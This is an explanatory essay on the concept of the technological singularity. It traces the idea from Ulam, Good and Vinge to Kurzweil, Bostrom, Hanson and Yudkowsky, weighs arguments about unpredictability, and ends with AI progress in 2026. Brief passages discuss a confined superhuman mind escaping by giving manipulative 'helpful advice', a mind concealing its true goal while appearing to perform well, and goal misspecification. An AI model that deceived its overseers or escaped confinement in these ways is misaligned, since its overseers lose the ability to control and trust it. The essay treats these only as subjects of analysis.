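# The technological singularity as a concept: unpredictability, discontinuity and the comparison with intelligent design

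## The word and the three claims it combines

The technological singularity is a predicted period or event in which smarter-than-human intelligence transforms technology and society. Most writers on the subject expect artificial intelligence to cause it, though some would also count human brains improved by drugs, genetics or implants. They expect the change to be very fast, and many add that nobody living before it can know what comes after. The idea developed among mathematicians and science-fiction writers in the second half of the twentieth century and reached a wide public through a 2005 book by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. By 2026 people were saying that the singularity had begun. Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, said in July that the world was now in it, and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that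 it had begun that year.

The word "singularity" covers three claims, one about the speed of progress, one about the existence of superhuman minds and one about the limits of prediction. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the others, so it is hard to judge whether someone who uses the word is right without first asking what they mean by it.

### A singularity in mathematics and in physics

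In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops having a well-behaved value. An example is the function 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is a fixed future date, both in years. Ten years before T, the value is 0.1. One year before, it is 1; one day before, about 365; one second before, more than 31 million. The function exceeds any number, however large, if t is close enough to T. At T, the formula requires dividing by zero, so it has no value.

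Many fast-growing quantities never reach infinity in a finite time. The physicist Richard Jones, in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, gives the example of engineers who make a device 20 per cent better every year. The yearly gain keeps getting bigger, but there is no date on which the device becomes infinitely good. This is exponential growth, meaning growth at a constant percentage rate. At 20 per cent a year, 100 becomes 120, then 144, then 173, and after 38 years about 102,000, which is large but finite. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size. If a quantity doubles in 50 years, again in 25, again in 12½, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into a century, and the formula reaches infinity in year 100. The function 1/(T − t) grows this way. Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts out like an exponential and then slows towards a ceiling. With a ceiling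 of 1,000, equal steps of time might give 10, 20, 39, 75, 139, 244, 393, 564, 721, 838, 912.

Of these, only the hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite time, has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed "infinite progress" among the meanings of "technological singularity" but added that few people, if any, find it plausible.

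Physicists use the word "singularity" for places where their theories give infinite answers, and the best-known is the centre of a black hole. When a large enough star collapses into a black hole, Einstein's theory of gravity gives an infinite density at the centre. Jones takes infinities like this as a sign that the theory no longer applies and that we need different physics there. Some distance out from the centre is the event horizon. Inside it, gravity is too strong for light to escape, so people outside can't see in. Nothing becomes infinite at the horizon, and according to the standard theory, somebody falling into a very large black hole would cross it without noticing anything odd.

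A writer who compares the technological singularity to a black hole may have in mind either the centre, where the known laws of physics fail for everyone, or the horizon, which blocks the view only for those who stay outside.

### From a conversation to a forecast

An early use of the word "singularity" for technological change appears in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found computer science and died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point after which people could no longer live in the ways they were used to.

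Ulam's account consists of that one sentence. He gives no date and does not say which of the two men chose the word. "Essential singularity" is a technical term in the mathematics of complex numbers. Near such a point a function swings so wildly that it comes as close as you like to every possible value, whereas 1/(T − t) simply grows near T. In that technical sense the phrase would suggest erratic behaviour more than growth, though Ulam gives no sign that anyone meant it that way.

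He also doesn't mention intelligent machines, and he places the remark right after von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science. Von Neumann's own 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, also suggests that he was thinking of ordinary technological progress. In it he argued that the industrial revolution had been safe as long as it had new territory to spread into, and that in the twentieth century it had run out of room. Vinge (1993), who later made the word famous, concluded in *Technological Singularity* that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

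The idea of machines that design better machines comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician. In an early version, published in *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much on one with that of a baby, and a little more to reach the baby Newton. Its builders would then educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good thought science would develop explosively at that stage.

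His better-known statement dates from 1965. It runs in steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
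5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 3 is fairly secure. If people could build the first such machine, a much better designer should be able to build a better one. Step 4 is harder to establish, because a series of improvements can go on forever and still add up to very little. If the first redesign adds 50 points of ability, the next 25, the next 12½ and so on, the total gain never reaches 100. Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on the dangers of AI, later used a comparison with nuclear fission to state the missing condition, which is that each improvement must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between parts of the process. Forethought's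 *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates a loop in which AI improves software from loops in which it improves chip design and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

Quotations of step 5 often stop before the proviso about docility, as Sandberg's does, which makes Good sound much more carefree than he was. He was still hopeful, and believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early, according to the quotations collected by organism.earth in *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. He also thought, wrongly, that one would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. When he described the intelligence explosion, he did not argue that the future beyond it was unknowable.

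Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, supplied that part: he made superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity and argued that human beings cannot foresee what such intelligence will do. He first compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, writing in a January 1983 magazine piece that it would be as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" there (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*). Strictly, a black hole's horizon blocks the view, but the centre also suits Vinge's purpose. Brand (1999) reports in *The Singularity* that the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote that the laws of science and our ability to predict would both break down at the centre. In the notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge explained the mathematical analogy as a place where some regularity disappears, whether or not anything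 becomes infinite, and the physical one as a place where the rules change and what lies beyond becomes less knowable.

Kurzweil forecast the Singularity, a merger of human and machine intelligence, for about 2045. He based this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which information technology improves exponentially. He took his metaphor from the event horizon. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) compares the difficulty of seeing past the Singularity with that of seeing into a black hole. When a critic pointed out that exponentials never reach infinity, Kurzweil agreed in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) and said that infinity had never been the metaphor. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) is slightly less clear, because it introduces the physical meaning of the word through the infinitely dense centre. But it still uses the metaphor of a horizon, one that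 people will pass through. Kurzweil says he means only our present inability to comprehend so radical a shift, and that people will enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt.

### Taking the claims apart

In 1998 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, commenting on Vinge, complained that different authors meant different things by "the singularity", and that even a single author sometimes used it in more than one sense. He separated three claims. Verticality is the claim that technological progress will become so fast that a graph of it would look nearly vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that there will be minds far exceeding the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Unpredictability is the claim that what follows cannot be known in advance. Bostrom stressed that this is much stronger than the uncontroversial claim that we know little about the distant future.

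Vinge seems to believe all three, but each could be true without the others.

Fast progress doesn't require superhuman minds. Suppose somebody copied a competent engineer's mind into a computer and ran a billion copies. None would be cleverer than the original, but in the growth models that Sandberg reviewed, extremely rapid growth is likely once minds can be copied.

Superhuman machine intelligence doesn't require fast progress either. Sandberg describes a model, which he credits to Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. If all humans fall between 95 and 105 on some scale, and machines start at zero and gain one point a year, they will score below every human for 95 years. Over the next ten they will pass everyone, and then they will keep improving. It would feel like an explosion to people living through those ten years, even though machines were still gaining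 only one point a year.

Unpredictability is much older than computers. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", situations in which a cause too small to notice decides a large outcome. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* repeats some of his examples, including a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside and the little word that starts a war. Bostrom's claim is broader because it covers everything after a certain date. Still, enough singular points in a row could make long-range forecasting impossible even in a society of ordinary people whose technology hardly changed.

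Even verticality and superintelligence together would not establish unpredictability. Bostrom was not at all sure that prediction would fail in that case. If it did not fail, he asked, should we say that there had been no Singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it? He called this a purely verbal question, and it is, but people who answer it differently can argue for a long time without noticing that they disagree only about the word.

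Nine years later, Yudkowsky divided the subject by arguments, not by conclusions as Bostrom had. He found three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School and main advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide | Progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so we can date future inventions with fair precision |
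| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the resulting future will differ from ours in kind | To know what a superhuman mind would do you must be as smart as it is, so the future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement triggers more than one other, and the process races to superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

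The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky says, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is somebody who extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. This person is trying to predict the work of superhuman minds, which would be impossible if the strong event-horizon claim were true. The same person assumes that chips will keep improving at the pace human engineers set, but under the strong explosion claim the engineers would by then be thinking at the speed of transistors. In July 2026 Altman described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is a version of accelerating change and far from Vinge's view.

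The schools do not match Bostrom's claims one for one. The strong event-horizon claim is the same as his unpredictability claim. The explosion school combines superintelligence with a mechanism that might produce verticality. Accelerating change is a weaker claim than verticality, because a curve can accelerate for centuries without ever seeming steep to the people alive at the time.

Sandberg had his own list in the late 1990s, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported in 1998. One version was the Transcension, in which people augment themselves or move their minds into computers and become something unknowable. Another was the Wall, or Prediction Horizon, a date after which things are too strange to foresee. The third was the Inflexion Point, where a logistic curve is at its steepest and begins to slow, which in the numerical example above happens around 500. Unlike the other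 two, it makes the Singularity the moment when acceleration ends. Yudkowsky dismissed it as a definition without an argument. By 2009 Sandberg was counting nine meanings, though he thought the main ones fell into three groups close to Yudkowsky's.

Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of his three early versions. He said it is so overwhelming that people easily come to see it as destiny and stop asking questions. Bostrom's list does not include destiny, and a person could accept or reject everything on the list without believing in destiny. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor compared the Singularity to intelligent design. This criticism therefore concerns a fourth question, whether people who expect the Singularity assume that history has a goal.

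## Vinge's argument that superhuman minds end prediction

Vinge wrote about enhanced minds long before he used the word "singularity" for their consequences. The hero of his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is a chimpanzee whom researchers have raised to human intelligence. In a 2003 interview with the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge dated his first use of "singularity" in its present sense to 1982, on a panel at a meeting of AI researchers. In a 2001 interview quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled thinking at that meeting that once machines equalled people, the creative impetus would no longer come from us, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable".

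Vinge gave the full argument in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He argued that progress would escape human control and that the resulting world would be beyond human understanding. The two claims depend on different kinds of superhuman mind, and much of the difficulty lies in getting from one to the other.

### Four routes and a date

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

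- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that wake up, together with their users, as a superhuman mind;
- links between people and computers so close that we could fairly call the users superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely much easier than building AI from nothing, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. Of the ways to amplify it, the Internet seemed to him to be advancing fastest.

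Vinge saw the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as a further reason for confidence. How much confidence it adds depends on whether the routes can fail separately. If each of the four had a 30 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76 per cent. But Vinge also said that all except the biological route depend largely on better computer hardware, and in notes from 2003 he added that the biological route depends on it indirectly. All four would therefore be set back if hardware stopped improving.

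The steady improvement of hardware was also the main basis for Vinge's prediction that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

A date of this kind requires a guess at how much hardware a mind needs, and in 1993 the guesses differed widely. Vinge described a workshop held the previous August, where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most participants accepted an estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. A few suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing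 power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in 66, so computers could have matched the brain by 2012 or not until 2058. Vinge expected the software to take longer still. When Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, asked him how far into the future he would like to travel, he chose fifty years, long enough for the Singularity to have happened or for the reasons against it to have become clear.

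### How progress runs away

The runaway is an argument about how quickly different creatures can test an idea. It goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection tests designs in the world. A new kind of wing or instinct succeeds or fails through the lives and deaths of actual animals.
2. Humans can test designs in their heads. Someone can imagine a bridge falling down without building it, and on many problems this is thousands of times faster than natural selection.
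3. Machines will be able to run such simulations much faster than brains do.
4. Among the things that faster minds can design are more intelligent minds, which will finish the next round sooner, so the time between advances keeps shrinking.

Step 2 is a fair observation about the past. Step 3 provides the speed-up, but it works only if thinking is what limits progress. Suppose a new drug takes a year of thought and a year of trials in patients. A mind that thinks a million times faster will finish the thinking in about half a minute, but the trials will still take a year. To do better, it would have to simulate patients accurately enough to make the trials unnecessary, and Vinge gave no argument that it could. Step 4 is Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge's only support for it was that there "seems no reason why" progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent beings, which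 does not address the problem of shrinking gains.

Vinge was more cautious about this half of the argument when he replied to a group of critics in 1998. He called near-vertical progress "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence and said he inferred it mostly by analogy with the past. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that the analogy doesn't establish how much progress speeds up when processors get faster.

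### A dog that thinks fast

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results safely. Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house with limited access to data. Your captors think a million times more slowly than you do, so one of your years lasts about 32 seconds for them. Over several years of your time, he argued, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

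Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weakly superhuman". He guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though at a million times human speed, three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years inside. Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed, but he admitted that it was hard to say what. To illustrate the difference, he asked the reader to imagine a dog's mind running very fast. If it were also sped up a million times, it would live through a thousand years in under nine hours, and Vinge doubted that it would arrive at a single human insight. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

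A faster mind reaches results sooner, but its structure limits which results it can reach. This distinction comes up only as an aside in the discussion of confinement, but I think most of the argument depends on it.

The runaway requires only weak superhumanity, because it depends on fast simulation, but unpredictability requires strong superhumanity. A city of sped-up humans might outpace everyone's forecasts, but people could understand what it had done if they had enough time to study it. For the runaway to lead to unpredictability, fast minds must succeed in building minds with a different structure, and those minds must surpass ours roughly as ours surpass dogs'. Vinge found both plausible. His example of a sped-up dog shows that such a gap exists between dogs and humans, but leaves open whether a similar gap could exist between humans and some other kind of mind.

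### The opaque wall

Vinge's first evidence that people cannot see past the Singularity came from his fellow science fiction writers. Those who write "hard" science fiction try to work out specific stories about what technology may do, and Vinge reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it in the near future, and even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to a post-human age. Vinge told Blaschke that he got around the problem by inventing a disaster that sets technology back or, in his space novels, a galaxy divided into zones that restrict progress.

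Vinge was describing how hard it is to write fiction about superhuman minds. A novelist needs characters, motives and conversation, and Vinge said that part of the trouble was that neither he nor his readers were post-human. Predicting only whether a superhuman civilisation would use more energy than ours requires much less, and could be possible even if a novelist can't portray that civilisation convincingly.

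From here on, Vinge relies mostly on comparisons with animals. He wrote that Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. When he asked what would happen a month or two after the Singularity, he said, "I have only analogies to point to", and cited the rise of humankind. He later used other animals. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), a tadpole speculates on wetlands management, and in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he wrote that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

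These comparisons convey the size of the gap Vinge had in mind, but they assume the point in dispute. A flatworm cannot form theories of any kind, including theories of opera, but humans can. Humans also have writing and mathematics, and can reason about things they cannot picture. Hanson, Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen later challenged Vinge on whether these abilities are enough to understand a superhuman mind in outline.

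Only one part of Vinge's argument does not rely on a comparison with animals. He suggested that strongly superhuman minds will probably communicate at widely varying rates, some far faster than speech. Minds in such close contact could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. Our notions of good and evil would no longer apply, because they assume isolated, unchanging minds with only limited communication between them.

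All of this depends on the premise about communication, which Vinge called likely but did not defend. If he was right, people would be unsure how to judge such a world, including whether anybody has died when two persons merge permanently. They could still foresee it, as Vinge had just done in some detail. He went further in a 1996 essay that he attached to his replies to critics. There he imagined a worldwide system of billions of nodes, in which very large minds form to work on a hard problem and then break up into smaller souls, perhaps of human size. He also did not think that all ethics would fail. He hoped that a rule he remembered from Good might survive, that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you.

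### What would have counted against him

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he could be wrong if brains turned out to do far more computing than most people supposed. In that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work that further progress required. People would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". Progress would end, though people would probably see the period as a golden age.

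Ten years later he decided that he had missed the strongest objection, which was that people might have enough raw computing power but never learn to organise it with software. He proposed a half-serious law, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, which states that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Going from a thousand units of hardware to a million would then only double what the software could do, and exponential growth in hardware would give only linear gains. He had conceded in 1998 that he had no way to measure "effectiveness", but he did name signs that would support the law, such as the failure of ever larger software projects and weaker demand for faster chips. If engineers instead turned to unpredictable, biological methods for their most powerful systems, Vinge thought, the Singularity was probably on its way.

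A slow transition would also weaken Vinge's argument. He called a transition of hours or days a hard takeoff, and one of years or decades a soft takeoff. He hoped for a soft one, since people would have time to plan and, if they were amplifying their own intelligence, might keep up. But in that case superhuman minds could arrive without making the future unpredictable, because at each stage someone would be intelligent enough to foresee the next.

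By 2005 Vinge was presenting the Singularity as one scenario among several. In April, he warned an audience of computer professionals against accepting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and set the Singularity beside a collapse of electronics, a future of permanent legacy software and a world of ubiquitous law enforcement. In September, he called it "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely non-catastrophic future. He now described what lay beyond it as "less knowable", whereas ten years earlier he had told Kelly that it was "completely unknowable". His position did not soften steadily, as his flatworm comparison of 2007 shows. In 1998 he had admitted to having no "killer argument" for the strong version, but said that his intuition supported it.

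### His window in late 2026

Vinge (2010) kept the dates of 2005 to 2030, so in December 2026 his window has four years left. The software failure he feared has not happened. The leading AI systems are neural networks, which get their abilities from training rather than from engineers writing out each step. This is close to the biological approach he had told people to look for. Progress has come mainly through AI, the route he thought harder than amplifying human minds.

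AI progress has also been fast. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 159 in March 2026. In *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Another measure is the length of the tasks AI can complete, judged by how long they take people. The evaluation group METR used to estimate that this length doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's early-2026 update, it has doubled about every three and a half months for recent models.

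Vinge's runaway would look from outside like shrinking doubling times, but a single large improvement in method could also produce them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* places the speed-up around the time developers began training models to reason at length and giving them more computing power for it. One of its four measures, which draws on a coding test with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Supporting step 4 would require an estimate of how much of the gain came from AI's own work on AI, which can't be determined from either the index or the task lengths.

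Vinge's dates were also for a demanding event, the arrival of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", as he put it in 2007. A model can be far ahead of people at many things and still fall short of that. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) passed on a reviewer's complaint that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, asked to make a new level for a video game, worked for two hours and then stopped to ask which of two obscurely named video files one of its own reviewing agents writes to. Altman and Clark may still be right that a transition has begun. Vinge noted in 2005 that even the exact beginning and end of a soft takeoff might be a matter of debate.

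## What can be predicted about minds smarter than ours

Vinge called the world after the Singularity "unknowable", but he never settled how much the word ruled out. It could mean any of four things:

- Nobody can give probabilities, because there are no grounds for calling one outcome likelier than another.
- Nobody can foresee the details, such as which inventions will come, though the broad outcome may be clear.
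- Nobody will understand the results, even afterwards and with plenty of time to study them.
- Nobody can imagine the experience of being a superhuman mind, or of living among such minds.

Being unable to imagine a mind's experience hardly affects our ability to forecast what it will do. Forecasting would become impossible only if we could assign no probabilities at all. No human knows what it is like to navigate by echo, but zoologists can predict that bats will come out at dusk and catch insects. The "opaque wall" that Vinge's fellow novelists ran into was largely an inability to imagine details and experiences.

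### The critics of 1998

In 1998 Hanson organised a public debate on Vinge's idea. He invited Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson, among others listed in his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. For two weeks in September, anyone could join in on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would help them overcome human limits. A later reprint, Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, collects comments by eight contributors, including Hanson, Bostrom and Nielsen.

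Hanson disputed Vinge's claim that posthumans would be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish. The comparison assumes that understanding comes in levels, and that no creature can understand what is a few levels above it. Hanson thought that the sciences of language, logic and computation instead suggest a sharp division between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and restricted ones, which can't. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem to have no abstract understanding of anything. Humans are general systems, and so are some very stupid computer programs, which can follow almost anything explained in enough detail. Groups can also manage what is too complex for one person, as teams already do when they run systems that no single member understands. Hanson expected the usual increase in uncertainty as we look further ahead, but no point beyond which we can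 predict nothing.

The goldfish comparison therefore fails. It is harder to say whether generality is enough for understanding, because "enough detail" could be a great deal of detail. In *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson later made Hanson's division more exact by comparing minds with models of computation. A machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot do some simple things, such as check whether the brackets balance in an expression of any length. A Turing machine, which has unlimited memory, can. No third kind of machine appears to outclass Turing machines in the same way, because past a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, only faster or slower. Damien Sullivan had made much the same argument in Hanson's debate. He thought a superhuman mind would differ from ours as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs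 from one with 4 kilobytes, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch.

If that is right, people could follow the history of a much faster mind, but only, as Aaronson says, in "extreme slow motion". He imagined a mind that runs ten thousand times as fast as ours, so following one day of its thought would take 27 years. People can also follow every step of a calculation without knowing what it is for, so being able to simulate a mind does not guarantee understanding it.

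Bostrom thought we could still predict a lot about a superintelligence, though he agreed that people might never grasp what it would feel like to live in a posthuman world, and that in this sense we might be the goldfish. He reasoned that a superintelligence would have goals and technology good enough to achieve them, so anyone who knew its values could predict roughly how it would arrange the matter within its reach. One of his examples was a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. We could predict that it would make a lot of park benches, even without knowing how.

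On this view, predicting what happens after the Singularity depends largely on who builds the first superintelligence and what they want. Bostrom believed that the superintelligence would keep its builders' values unless somebody made a serious mistake. He also admitted that knowing its goal may not help much in predicting the result. If the goal is as much pleasure as possible, for example, nobody can picture the result because nobody knows what arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure.

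His second, more practical complaint was that if we could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well. As far as anyone could tell, caution would be as likely to end in disaster as recklessness. The unpredictability claim could be discouraging and still be true, but people who hold it can't consistently recommend a policy as well. Vinge, for example, wanted people to have time to plan, but nobody can plan for something they know nothing about.

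Nielsen said that predicting only means giving different futures unequal probabilities. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain whether Bill Clinton or Bob Dole would win, but the evidence made a Clinton victory very likely, and that was a useful prediction. The claim that all futures are equally likely after the Singularity, which a defender of Vinge might make, is hard to state because the probabilities depend on how the futures are divided. If superintelligences either expand into space or stay at home, equal chances give expansion 50 per cent. If expansion is then divided into fast and slow, equal chances for all three futures give it 67 per cent, though nothing has been learned. Somebody who is truly ignorant should therefore give no probabilities at all, but a single well-supported exclusion would show that we are not that ignorant. Nielsen's example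 was sending signals faster than light. If special relativity is right, anyone who can do that can also send a signal into the past, which gives us good reason to think that no mind will ever do either.

He made only modest claims for such predictions. He called limits from physics "arguably not so interesting" and wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would evolve, since we predict this badly even for our own society.

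Hanson asked Vinge to disown the word "unknowable", which he thought had given a lot of clever people an excuse to stop thinking. Sandberg likened it to an appeal to God's will. In an answer sent through Hanson on 16 September, Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that this left the form of the post-human world entirely open, and that he liked speculating about it. The claim in this form is hard to dispute, but it is also close to Hanson's fog, since it still allows people to assign probabilities and to understand a good deal.

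### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Vinge never made the best argument for his own position. The philosopher Karl Popper had published it in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, against Marxists and others who believed they had found the laws of history. It runs:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of our own knowledge by scientific methods.
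3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.

Popper argued that no predictor, human or machine, can work out its own future results ahead of time. To predict next year's discovery in full, you would have to say what it is, and then you would have made the discovery this year. If we cannot predict the growth of our own knowledge, we presumably cannot predict what minds that learn far faster will know.

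Yudkowsky made a similar argument about skill. His contribution to the 1998 debate had been the most extreme. He answered the question of what life would be like after the Singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Ten years later he made a narrower claim, using chess as an example. If you could always predict a grandmaster's moves, you could make them yourself and play just as well. So if the grandmaster is much better than you, there must be many moves you can't predict.

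You can predict that a grandmaster will beat a club player even if you can't predict his moves. Chess organisations rate players on the Elo scale, which turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. If the difference is D, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). For a grandmaster rated 2,600 against a club player rated 1,800, D is 800 and the expected score is 0.99. The formula uses only the ratings, so somebody who doesn't know how the knight moves could apply it. But if you guessed each of the grandmaster's moves correctly half the time, which would be very good, your chance of getting forty in a row would be about one in a trillion.

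Yudkowsky stressed that this kind of uncertainty is different from randomness. Suppose you assign a probability to each move the grandmaster might make in every position, then replace him with a machine that picks its moves at random with those probabilities. You are exactly as uncertain about each of the machine's moves as you were about the grandmaster's. But you would be foolish to bet on the machine, because it will sooner or later give away its queen. You are confident in the grandmaster because you know what he is trying to do and that he is good at it.

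Popper allowed for predictions like this. He wrote that his argument did not rule out every social prediction, and that an economist, for instance, could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. The argument ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge shapes events. Even then, people can sometimes foresee what kind of thing is coming. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914, although nobody could have described a working one before the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938. Unlike real atomic bombs, the ones in his novel kept exploding for days.

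A defender of Vinge could object to the chess example because chess has fixed rules and only three results. A grandmaster cannot win by inventing a new piece, but a superintelligence might do something similar, and our list of possible outcomes would then omit the one that happened. Popper's argument is strong here. If the broad outcome depends on a discovery, such as whether a cheap defence exists against a new weapon, we cannot predict the outcome without knowing what will be discovered.

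### When nobody knows the goal

Suppose there is an even chance that someone has paid the grandmaster to lose. He is still just as good at chess, and he can lose to a club player as reliably as he can beat one, so his chance of winning is now about 50 per cent. You know the game will almost certainly end the way he wants, but you don't know which result that is. Watching him play might help, but a grandmaster who wanted to hide the bribe would play well for thirty moves first.

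Bostrom's method of forecasting has the same weakness. It works well if we know the superintelligence's goal, but a mistake about that goal matters more as the superintelligence becomes more capable. A powerful mind can turn a small difference in goals into a very different universe. If builders want people to be happy but give their machine the goal of getting people to report that they are happy, a forecast based on what the builders want will be badly wrong, even though the two goals looked similar at the start.

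Some predictions about a superintelligence don't require knowing its goal. Bostrom expected one to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, because more matter and energy would help it make park benches, pleasure or almost anything else. He also thought economics would predict some of the behaviour of superintelligences that competed with one another. Both forecasts seem reasonable for minds that want as much as possible of something. They fail for a mind that wants only a little or prefers to leave the galaxy as it is, and Bostrom gave no estimate of how common such minds would be.

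### Proved limits and assumed ones

Nielsen hoped that computer science would supply firmer limits. His example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. He wrote that this problem is provably impossible to solve efficiently, even on a quantum computer. That is correct for ordinary computers, but the proof for quantum computers needed a further assumption, which was widely believed in 1998 but which nobody had proved.

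In the autumn of 2026, AI systems refuted several of them. The most prominent was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to decide whether the switches can be set so that every rule is satisfied. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. Some methods are much faster than trying every setting, but in 1999 all known methods still took exponential time. The hypothesis states that this is unavoidable because, for some constant c greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

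In late October OpenAI released an algorithm that beats this bound for every c, however small, once n is large enough. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the algorithm came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Anthropic followed with its own refutation, and its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the discovery to an internal research model.

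The refutation is less drastic than it sounds. In the exponent, OpenAI's algorithm replaces the constant c with a quantity that shrinks as n grows, roughly log log n divided by the square root of log n. Ignoring constant factors and taking logarithms to base 2, that quantity is 1 for about 65,000 switches. It falls to a half only at 2^256 switches, which is not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow also warned that the algorithm gives nothing new for other hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, and that the many results people had derived from the hypothesis may still be true, although they have lost their support.

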